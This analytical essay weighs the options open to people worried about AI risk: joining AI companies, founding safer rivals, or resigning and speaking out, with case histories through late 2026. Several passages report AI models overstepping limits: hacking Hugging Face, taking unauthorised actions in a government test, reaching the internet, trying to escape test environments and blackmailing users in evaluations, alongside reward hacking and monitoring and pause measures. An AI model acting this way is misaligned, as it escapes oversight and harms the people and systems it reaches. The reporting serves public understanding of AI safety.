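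Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it first seemed. Habryka estimated total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano accepted that, and guessed that powerful AI would have come one to four weeks later if ChatGPT had not been released. At the illustrative rate of one percentage point of risk per lost month, the release would have added between a quarter of a point and almost a full point of risk. Christiano would put the added risk lower, because so little work on reducing the risk was being done each week in 2018.

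They still disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF. Habryka pointed to Bing Chat, the Microsoft chatbot that threatened users in February 2023. One commentator had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF, and if so, RLHF may have made ChatGPT a viable product. Christiano compared two OpenAI models, one with RLHF and one without, and saw only a modest improvement. Neither comparison isolates the effect of RLHF, because the first depends on a guess about Microsoft's methods and the two OpenAI models may have differed in other ways.

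Another critic argued that Christiano's work made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner has a real effect, and that any harm has to be weighed against the good. Both points are right, but the appeal to inevitability doesn't help him much, because it would reduce the benefit of his work along with the harm. He still has to show that the benefit was larger.

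It is hard to show that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has reduced the risk of extinction. When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, it acknowledged that RLHF will not scale to superintelligence, because people can't reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. RLHF's value for preventing extinction therefore lies mostly in later research that builds on it, and much of that value is still speculative, whereas its commercial value was immediate.

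The case suggests that the labels "safety work" and "capabilities work" are a poor guide to whether someone should do a project. The training that made models follow instructions also made them worth paying for. Anthropic's advice data likewise makes models both safer and more useful to customers, who will trust an AI agent with more work if it doesn't blackmail people. Christiano himself doesn't think progress on RLHF automatically counts as progress on alignment. He wants an argument that each project addresses an important failure.

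One expert in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, a collection of replies about jobs that advance capabilities, would ask whether the work removes a bottleneck to general AI, for example by making it cheaper to train large models that understand the world. RLHF mostly makes an existing model easier to use, so it does fairly well on that test. But the expert would also ask whether the work encourages others to spend more on AI, which was Habryka's complaint about RLHF.

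### Influence over decisions

To delay a dangerous release, an employee has to learn of the danger in time and persuade someone with the power to act, and the company has to be willing to accept the consequences of a delay. Few employees are in a position to do this, and 80,000 Hours thinks the hope of influencing a company's decisions shouldn't be a big reason to join one. One of its anonymous experts would favour taking a capabilities job to lobby for safety only if the job were very senior. Another suggests spending at least 95% of working time doing the job well and the rest questioning what the company is doing, because criticism is far more powerful coming from a high performer.

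In August 2026, OpenAI stopped training an advanced model and said it was slowing the development and release of new ones because of security and alignment concerns, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*. So a frontier company can slow down, at least for a while. But it is hard to know how much credit OpenAI's safety staff deserve, because the company's models had broken into Hugging Face only a month earlier, and managers may have wanted a pause for their own reasons.

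In September, OpenAI's chief scientist used *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) to call for stronger safeguards and international coordination. According to Fortune, he wants companies to slow down voluntarily and also wants mandatory safety rules. Few people have more say over what a frontier company builds, but he still doesn't want to rely on persuasion from inside alone. On the same day, OpenAI published an account of how it uses AI to speed up its own research. A month later, a safety employee left and called the company's safety culture broken (Morales, 2026, *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*). The departure followed the Hugging Face break-in and the failure of a kill switch.

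Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is unusually well placed to share evidence of danger, set good standards for the industry and support the right regulations. But he is wary of any plan that relies on the company doing such things at a crippling cost to its business. That is a serious limitation. An employee may well win a few weeks of extra testing, but the most important decision may be whether to abandon a dangerous model while rivals press on, and the company could lose its place at the frontier if it did.

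### Joining, and being able to leave

80,000 Hours asked 22 people for anonymous advice on whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take a job that advances capabilities, and 11 replied. It picked people it knew to have a range of views, so the number of answers on each side means little. At one extreme, an expert writes that nobody has a plan to keep general AI from destroying the world, so publishing advances or making AI companies look profitable is unacceptable. At the other, an expert thinks effective altruists worry too much about speeding up capabilities, because one engineer usually makes little difference and the benefits can easily outweigh the harm.

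The experts disagree partly about how much one person matters. One counts a newcomer as one more author among the roughly 6,000 at a leading machine-learning conference in 2021. Another, who is more worried, stresses that the top researchers and engineers account for a large share of all progress.

They also disagree about whether alignment research can get far before dangerous systems exist. One expert imagines a problem that takes 20 years to solve without general AI to study and 10 years with it, in a world that lasts only five years after someone invents it. Researchers could solve half the problem in those five years, so they would need ten years beforehand to solve the other half. Each year by which capabilities work shortens that earlier period would leave a twentieth of the problem unsolved. But if researchers could make no progress until general AI existed, losing a year beforehand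 would make no difference, and getting stronger models sooner would look much less harmful.

Several of the experts warn that the job can change the person. One expert would not be surprised if someone joined a company to learn skills, made friends there and came to dismiss the risk without hearing an argument that would have convinced them when they joined. That expert supports taking a capabilities job to build skills only if the person stays in touch with friends who worry about the risk and keeps reading about it.

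Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character and its constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. He thought his background suited him to the task, and after years of writing about AI companies from a distance, he wanted to see the pressures on them firsthand. He acknowledged the strong objection that most of the danger comes from AI systems that disobey their instructions, so better instructions may not help much.

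Kutasov and colleagues have since partly answered him. They trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the constitution doesn't directly discuss such scenarios. At least in current models, a good description of how an AI should behave can itself make the AI behave better.

Carlsmith also worried that Anthropic already employed so many safety-minded people that another might do more good elsewhere, and that such a large group in one place might start to think alike. He admits that he is adding to the problem. Before joining, he secured permission to write freely about AI, except about his own work for the company, and he says he would have a strong reason to leave if he could no longer do the public writing he wants to do. He also thinks nobody, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building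 superintelligence. The most promising plan he knows of is to get lucky or to have AI systems solve the problem.

Carlini had more practical reasons for choosing Anthropic in March 2025. He thought he could do the most good in the near term by influencing the design of models before their release, and he considered himself better at technical work than at advising others. He had also thought about founding a security nonprofit or becoming a professor, but he would have had to commit to either for two or three years to avoid wasting donors' money or other people's time. If Anthropic turned out to be terrible, he could leave after two months and nobody else would be worse off. He spent more than twenty hours questioning its staff, from the founders to junior researchers, and came away fairly confident that they cared about safety. Even so, his advice is "Never trust a company completely," and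 he signed up for only one year.

This is a good argument for someone who is unsure, provided they really can leave. Carlini had just left a job he describes as otherwise fantastic, and he recognises that being able to leave is a privilege. 80,000 Hours advises people to keep savings and to have friends outside the company, because generous pay keeps some employees there longer than they think they should stay.

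Also, if an employee finds a way to make models more powerful, the company still has it after they leave. One of the anonymous experts thinks that someone who had an insight that would bring general AI six months closer would probably do more harm than good by telling their employer.

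## Founding a more careful competitor

Someone who wouldn't trust any existing company with such an insight can start another one. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all did so partly because they feared what powerful AI would become in less careful hands. Their argument has changed little since 2010:

1. Powerful AI is coming whatever careful people do, because several organisations have the money and the motive to build it.
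2. How dangerous it is depends on how its developers build it, so it is better for careful people to be among the leaders.
3. A leading company can study the strongest models, including dangerous behaviour that weaker models don't yet show.
4. It can influence its rivals. If recruits and customers prefer a careful company, other companies have to match its precautions.
5. It has a voice in law. Opponents of a safety rule can't easily call it unworkable if a leading company already follows it.
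6. If these gains outweigh the harm of adding a competitor, the world is safer with the company than without it.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), gives the fullest recent version of the argument for founding a more careful competitor. He calls the fourth step the "Race to the Top". For example, when a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says the term doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

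This is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence, and a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz likes the mechanism, but he points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise what Anthropic is proud of, so rivals may get a false impression of what recruits care about.

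The main objection to founding a more careful competitor is that each new company speeds up the race. It attracts money that might not otherwise have gone into AI, and its products give rivals a reason to release theirs sooner. Amodei accepts that there is a tension, because a company has more influence over others when it leads, but leading also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is running one race to superintelligence and another to "the top", and drawing its rivals into both. He considers that a bad deal because he thinks Anthropic's "top" is still woefully inadequate.

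### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman turned the objection into a mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In the model, several teams compete to build powerful AI. Each team has a capability, x, and chooses a level of precaution, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest x − s wins. The winner's s is also the probability that its AI is safe.

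A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A is 0.3 ahead of team B, both know it, and both have an enmity of 0.5, meaning each values a safe win by the other half as much as its own. If A takes full precautions, B can win with precautions just below 0.7. That is worth about 0.7 to B, while letting A win safely is worth only 0.5, so B would overtake. A therefore has to cut its precautions to 0.6, where B no longer gains by overtaking. B could then win only by dropping to 0.3, and a 30% chance of winning safely is worth as much to B as a 60% chance that A wins safely. A then wins with a 40% chance of disaster.

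In general, the leader's precautions equal its lead divided by the runner-up's enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A's own enmity doesn't affect this. Even if A's founders would be delighted to see B win safely, they can't take precautions above 0.6 without B taking fewer and overtaking them.

Now suppose that worried people found a third team, C, with the same enmity.

- If C ends up between A and B, 0.1 behind A, A can afford precautions of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster doubles to 80%.
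- If C ends up well behind B, nothing changes.
- If C ends up 0.5 ahead of A, it can take full precautions and there is no disaster.

So in this model, founding a careful company helps if the company gets far ahead and does harm if it ends up close to the leader. Founding one could also help by reducing enmity, since an enmity of 0.3 would be low enough for A to take full precautions in the original race. But people who start a company because they distrust an existing one are unlikely to reduce enmity.

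Armstrong and his colleagues also found that information can increase the danger. The table gives the chance of disaster when every team has an enmity of 1 and a capability equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

A team that doesn't know where it stands keeps some precautions, because it may already be ahead. When every team knows the standings, the leader can take precautions only as large as its lead, and with two teams the lead averages one third.

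The model leaves out much of what founders hope to achieve. Its teams can't copy each other's safety methods, lose recruits to a more careful rival or lobby for a law that binds everyone. The model shows how much harm a careful company's influence might have to make up for, but it can't show that founding such a company is a mistake.

### Four attempts

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, when hardly anyone else was trying to build general AI. With so few rivals, a careful team could hope for a long lead. But the research was expensive, and in 2014 they sold the company to Google for a reported £400 million. They negotiated a ban on military uses of their technology and an ethics board to oversee it. Google never published the board's membership. DeepMind spent years seeking more legal independence, but the talks failed in 2021. In 2023 Google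 merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, and the combined group now builds Gemini, Google's competitor to ChatGPT.

OpenAI was founded to compete with Google. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. That December they and others announced OpenAI as a nonprofit. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project with similar values that came close to building general AI before it did.

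OpenAI needed far more computing power than donors would pay for, so in 2019 it created a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. OpenAI had been founded to stop Google from leading alone, but its release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made Google move faster, and Google rushed out a rival within months. In 2025 OpenAI turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a public mission against profit. The nonprofit kept formal control.

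Anthropic, in turn, was a response to OpenAI. Amodei had led research there, and several of the colleagues who left with him to found Anthropic in 2021 had worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the models that showed how much could be gained from scale. At first the founders tried not to speed up the race. They had a working version of Claude in 2022 but didn't release it until March 2023, after ChatGPT had come out.

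Anthropic maintained this restraint for about as long as it was behind its competitors. In June 2026 a new Claude model topped every major benchmark and briefly made the company the clear leader in publicly available AI, according to The Next Web. In November the outside evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had before late 2025. The company went public that month. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that it raised $81 billion, a record for an initial public offering.

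Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose founders tried to protect its mission through its ownership. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Public shareholders therefore have little power to make Anthropic race, and they can't make it slow down. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) counts this structure in the company's favour, along with a safety culture it calls relatively strong but still inadequate.

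Formal control can also fail when someone uses it. OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal power to remove Altman in November 2023, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave and he was back within five days. Nobody knows whether Anthropic's trustees would do better in a similar crisis.

In June 2024, a month after resigning from OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with two partners. They planned to build one product, a safe superintelligence, and sell nothing until that was ready, which they hoped would spare them commercial pressure. But they still planned to "advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead". The company had raised about $3 billion by April 2025. Later that year, Sutskever said he now saw more value in releasing AI gradually, so that people could see what was coming.

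A company that sells nothing may face less pressure to cut precautions, but it also gives up most of its influence over rivals, because it doesn't compete for customers or release safeguards for others to match. Safe Superintelligence is therefore a poor test of the race to the top.

The four histories don't prove that the founders made AI more dangerous. Researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and somebody would probably have scaled it up without OpenAI. But the claim that powerful AI was coming anyway was much weaker in 2010 than in 2021, and it grew stronger partly because earlier founders had acted on it. Musk, who left OpenAI's board in 2018, acted on it again in 2023 when he founded xAI, which he also presented as a safer alternative.

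### The spread and weakening of safety frameworks

The best evidence for a race to the top is the spread of safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie dangerous capabilities in a company's models to required safeguards. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, with numbered safety levels modeled on those used in laboratories that handle dangerous germs. If testing showed that a model could, for example, substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, the model moved up a level and Anthropic had to apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause if those safeguards weren't ready.

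OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That month, 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish frameworks of their own. California law now requires the largest developers to publish one.

Anthropic's example seems to have influenced the other companies, since its framework came first and theirs resembled it. But METR had developed the idea and urged companies to adopt it, and the British government had asked leading developers for their safety policies before its November 2023 summit. Some of these companies would probably have published something even if Anthropic hadn't existed.

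The frameworks led to some safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third safety level for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. It added filters to block such requests and tightened its security. But days earlier, it had revised its safety policy so that the security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

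OpenAI also weakened its framework in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This lets the least careful company lower the standard for the others, which is the opposite of what Amodei hopes for.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to pause. Semafor reports that the old policy required Anthropic to stop training any model that crossed a set threshold, unless it was sure the model would be safe. A board member wrote that the new version allowed more flexible responses instead of binding the company in advance. According to *The pause Anthropic deleted*, Anthropic now has to pause only if its own leaders decide both that the company is ahead in the race and that the danger has become material.

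Anthropic's reason was that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the world could end up less safe. The race model shows when that would be true. In the two-team example, suppose A promises to take full precautions whatever B does. B wins, but it no longer has to cut its precautions below 0.7, so the chance of disaster is 30%, compared with 40% if A had raced.

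If a third team is 0.1 behind B and A keeps its promise, B and the third team race each other. B can then take precautions of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Anthropic's argument works when there are several close rivals. It is stronger still if the rivals don't believe in the danger, whereas the model assumes that every team understands the risk and wants to avoid it. But whether B has a close rival behind it depends partly on how many companies have entered the race, including those founded to make it safer.

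### The pauses of 2026

Six months after Anthropic removed its promise, the companies began to pause anyway. Pacing means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up.

| Announced | Company | What it stopped | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in and signs of dangerous hacking ability in a new model |
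| Around 1 September | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents reported in July |
| 23 October | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days in September | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | A higher standard of safety, with no incident |

In August, OpenAI began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its largest planned run stayed on hold after the pause, while staff ran smaller ones to check the safeguards. OpenAI also expanded its automatic monitoring, which now uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If the monitors raise a serious alarm and staff can't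 show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI had found preliminary evidence that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in its safety framework. Fortune (2026) notes that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that point. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic, which had rolled back its own commitment in February. So the first safety framework to contribute to a public pause was OpenAI's, adopted after Anthropic had set the example. This partly supports the idea of a race to the top, but not the idea that the company founded for safety will keep the strictest promises.

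Anthropic's first pause followed two incidents. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the model kept treating its environment as a simulation despite evidence that it was connected to the live internet. Anthropic had already moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April. It then cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters and built a system to block models that try to escape their test environments.

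OpenAI had to stop training again in September, when a configuration error let a research model reach the internet. Before restarting, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed, and training resumed on 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

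Anthropic's November delay is different because no accident forced it. Amodei says the company postponed pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and make its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, harder to steal. Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the security and alignment work isn't good enough by January, Anthropic will wait longer. It has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

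Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely from the teams that train and run its models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

As a third measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research that would make future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The rule is an experiment, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The wait directly targets recursive self-improvement by delaying the use of each new model to build the next one.

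*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much time all this gains, using a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works with Daniel Kokotajlo.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
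| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty. Lifland's median estimate is that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Most of the progress isn't lost because Anthropic's researchers keep working while the training run is delayed. The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies to each new model.

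A delay of two or three days can still be worthwhile. At the illustrative rate of one percentage point of risk per lost month, it would lower the risk by nearly 0.1 points, which by Gowers's method is several million lives in expectation. But if Anthropic's presence in the race has brought powerful AI even one month closer, the delay offsets less than a tenth of that month.

### Did the company founded for safety behave differently?

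Anthropic took some steps in 2026 that OpenAI didn't. It delayed a training run even though there had been no accident, and it adopted a waiting period that no law required. In September it also committed, without waiting for its rivals, to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access employees have. These differences are real, but some are too new to judge.

After the summer's incidents, however, the two companies behaved much alike. Both paused for a matter of weeks, improved their monitoring, and blamed reinforcement learning that had rewarded models for reaching a goal by the wrong means. Both endorsed a letter from more than 1,100 AI company employees asking the US government to help build a way to slow development. On 12 September both chief executives called for a slower pace. On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's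 *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but they still consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

This resemblance could mean that the race to the top works and Anthropic has raised its rival's standards. It could also mean that a frightening summer, worried employees and the threat of regulation pushed both companies in the same direction. OpenAI's first pause came before Anthropic announced its own, which suggests that Anthropic's example wasn't the immediate cause.

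The pauses are also hard to check. One reader on LessWrong asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining a set of models and moved its computing power to the next stage of training, as it would have done anyway. Another answered that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan after the summer pauses that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

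Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after it announced that it was slowing down. If investors regularly react this way, companies will find it easier to be careful, as Amodei's theory predicts. But investors may have thought that a six-week slowdown wouldn't hurt the business. Anthropic also needs their approval less than most companies do, because its founders hold the decisive vote.

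Anthropic's record on the fifth step, influencing legislation, is mixed. Amodei wrote in June that the company and many other safety advocates had focused on measures such as transparency laws and limits on chip exports because nothing stronger seemed possible. In November he proposed federal laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He also wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, including those a company uses only internally. Lifland supports most of this. But a draft bill that leaked from Anthropic in the autumn would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz wasn't sure it was better than nothing. Amodei has since written that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

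### The case against stopping altogether

If slowing down is good, a careful company could go further and stop developing AI. Amodei thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that people can build it safely, with very small risks, if they make the right choices.

Lifland disagrees most about the last point. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and the US lead over China is far shorter than that, so the US would need an agreement with China. Amodei's essay says little about such an agreement. Lifland shares Amodei's fear of an authoritarian victory, but he would first pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to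 race whatever happened, he would resume research, but as slowly as the US could without losing.

In defense of Anthropic, one commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) argues that dropping out of the race alone would be a bad bet if things have about an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds superintelligence quickly, and only 60% when any other company in the race does.

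That is correct if Anthropic is sure to win and its presence doesn't affect how careful its rivals are. But suppose it has a one in three chance of winning, and competition from it lowers its rivals' chance of a good outcome from 60% to 50%. The overall chance of a good outcome is then a third of 80% plus two thirds of 50%, or 60%, the same as without Anthropic. If competition lowers the rivals' chance below 50%, the world would be better off without the company, even though Anthropic is by far the safest winner.

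The same calculation is less favourable for anyone thinking of founding another careful company, because a newcomer is much less likely to win than Anthropic. If it had a one in ten chance of winning, with the same 80% chance of a good outcome if it won and 60% if a rival did, it would do net harm by lowering the rivals' 60% by more than about two percentage points.

Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. In 2023 the company said in advance what would make it pause. Since February 2026 the decision has depended much more on its leaders' judgement, and they would now lose far more by stopping than they would have in 2023.

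## Resigning, speaking out and acting with colleagues

A company's leaders may have a lot to lose by stopping, but they also depend on staff they can't easily replace. Frontier companies compete for a small number of skilled researchers, most of whom could find work at a rival within weeks.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that someone who thinks an organisation is going wrong can leave it, which he called exit, or object and try to change it, which he called voice. Objecting takes more effort than leaving, and people do it only if they expect somebody to listen. Loyalty keeps them from leaving at the first disappointment, which gives them time to object.

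### How exit helps and hurts voice

Managers have more reason to listen to an objection if the objector might leave. Suppose, for illustration, that ten researchers ask for an extra week of safety testing before a release. Managers think there is a 30% chance that all ten will resign if refused, and that losing them would set the company back a month. Refusing then means an expected delay of nine days and agreeing means a delay of seven, so managers should agree. If they put the chance of resignation at 10%, the expected delay from refusing is only three days, and they would refuse the request.

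A threat to resign works only while the researchers are still at the company. Once they leave, the company can no longer keep them by meeting their demands, so it has no more reason to meet them.

Departures also change who is left. Hirschman noticed this on the Nigerian railways, which performed badly despite competition from lorries. The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* recounts that the businesses with the most reason to complain moved their cargo to the roads, and the managers of the subsidised railway hardly cared about the lost revenue. Hirschman feared the same would happen to public schools if the parents who cared most about quality moved their children to private ones. Psych Safety's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a summary of Hirschman's book, adds that easy exit can stop people from learning how to object well. That seems a danger for researchers with several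 job offers.

Suppose a team of 20 has four members who put the risk of catastrophe at 50% and sixteen who put it at 5%. The average estimate is 14%. If two of the worried members resign, the average falls to 10%, and if all four do, it falls to 5%. Nobody has changed their mind, but the next person to object will have fewer allies on the team.

There is some evidence of this sorting between companies. Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024. Jacob Coxon, who worked at both, wrote when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks well. According to Nolan, Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote that more senior employees are more worried. If he is right, resignations haven't yet removed the worried people from Anthropic's senior staff. Coxon and Marks were both giving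 personal impressions, however.

### The OpenAI board crisis

The most powerful threat to resign so far helped Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, against the board that had fired him. The company's nonprofit board removed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, voted for the removal along with the three directors who didn't work at the company, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo.

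Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and to anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to accept Microsoft's offer unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Late on 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats.

The threat was credible because the staff had jobs waiting, and their leaving would have left the board in charge of a company with few employees. The staff had several motives. Many were loyal to Altman, the board had barely explained its decision, and employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

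It is unclear how much the dispute concerned safety. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the affair for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. The crisis is therefore a poor test of whether a board could halt a dangerous model. It did show that staff can defeat a board within days when nearly all of them want the same thing, but people worried about extinction have never been that large a share of OpenAI's staff.

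### Contracts that barred criticism

By the following spring, some of the OpenAI researchers most worried about AI risk were leaving. The company asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, refused. He risked losing nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024, Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within days the company released most former employees from the promise.

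Leike resigned that same month, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". His complaint produced no comparable remedy, and OpenAI dissolved the team he had led. The substance of the two complaints probably mattered. Kokotajlo objected to one clause in a document that a journalist could print, and OpenAI could drop the clause and lose almost nothing. To satisfy Leike, the company would have had to give up computing power and change its priorities.

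In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published a letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because they cover reports of illegal acts and many of the risks they feared came from activity that was legal.

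The letter's signatories asked companies to end agreements that bar criticism over risks, provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts, build a culture that tolerates open criticism, and not retaliate against people who go public after other channels fail. California has since required the largest developers to set up an anonymous internal channel. The law gives staff much less than the signatories asked for, and the letter was only one of several influences on it.

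### The resignations of February 2026

Tech Brew's *One exit after another* counts four senior departures in one week of February 2026 and treats ethical concern as their common thread. Their stated reasons were quite different:

- Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that "the world is in peril" from several connected crises, including AI, and that he had felt constant pressure to set aside what mattered most.
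- Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She feared that advertising income would tempt the company to break its own rules.
- Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, co-founders of xAI, posted friendly farewells, and Elon Musk implied that he had pushed them out.

Only Sharma's letter was about anything like existential risk, so it would be misleading to describe all four as protests against the race to superintelligence.

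OpenAI also disbanded its seven-person mission alignment team that week. News emerged that it had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT, in January. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her firing had nothing to do with her objections. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove the firing was connected to her objections, and that this uncertainty is itself a warning to her former colleagues.

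None of these departures led to an obvious change in how the companies handled catastrophic risk. Anthropic removed its promise to pause in the same month that Sharma left.

The effect of resigning also depends on what the person does next. Sharma planned to study poetry and become "invisible", whereas Kokotajlo built an organisation that publishes forecasts and plans for slowing AI. Someone who leaves quietly gives up their influence inside the company without gaining much outside it.

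### The staff letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after news broke that OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, staff from several rival companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for deliberately slowing progress.

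The AI staff who asked the US for a way to pace AI did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The first day's signers included Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). A copy of the list saved that evening shows 867 names and 267 anonymous signers (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). By 12 August the total had reached 1,376 (Deseret News, 2026).

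Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count of signers from the first evening alongside the number of employees LinkedIn showed for each company.

| Company | Signers | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

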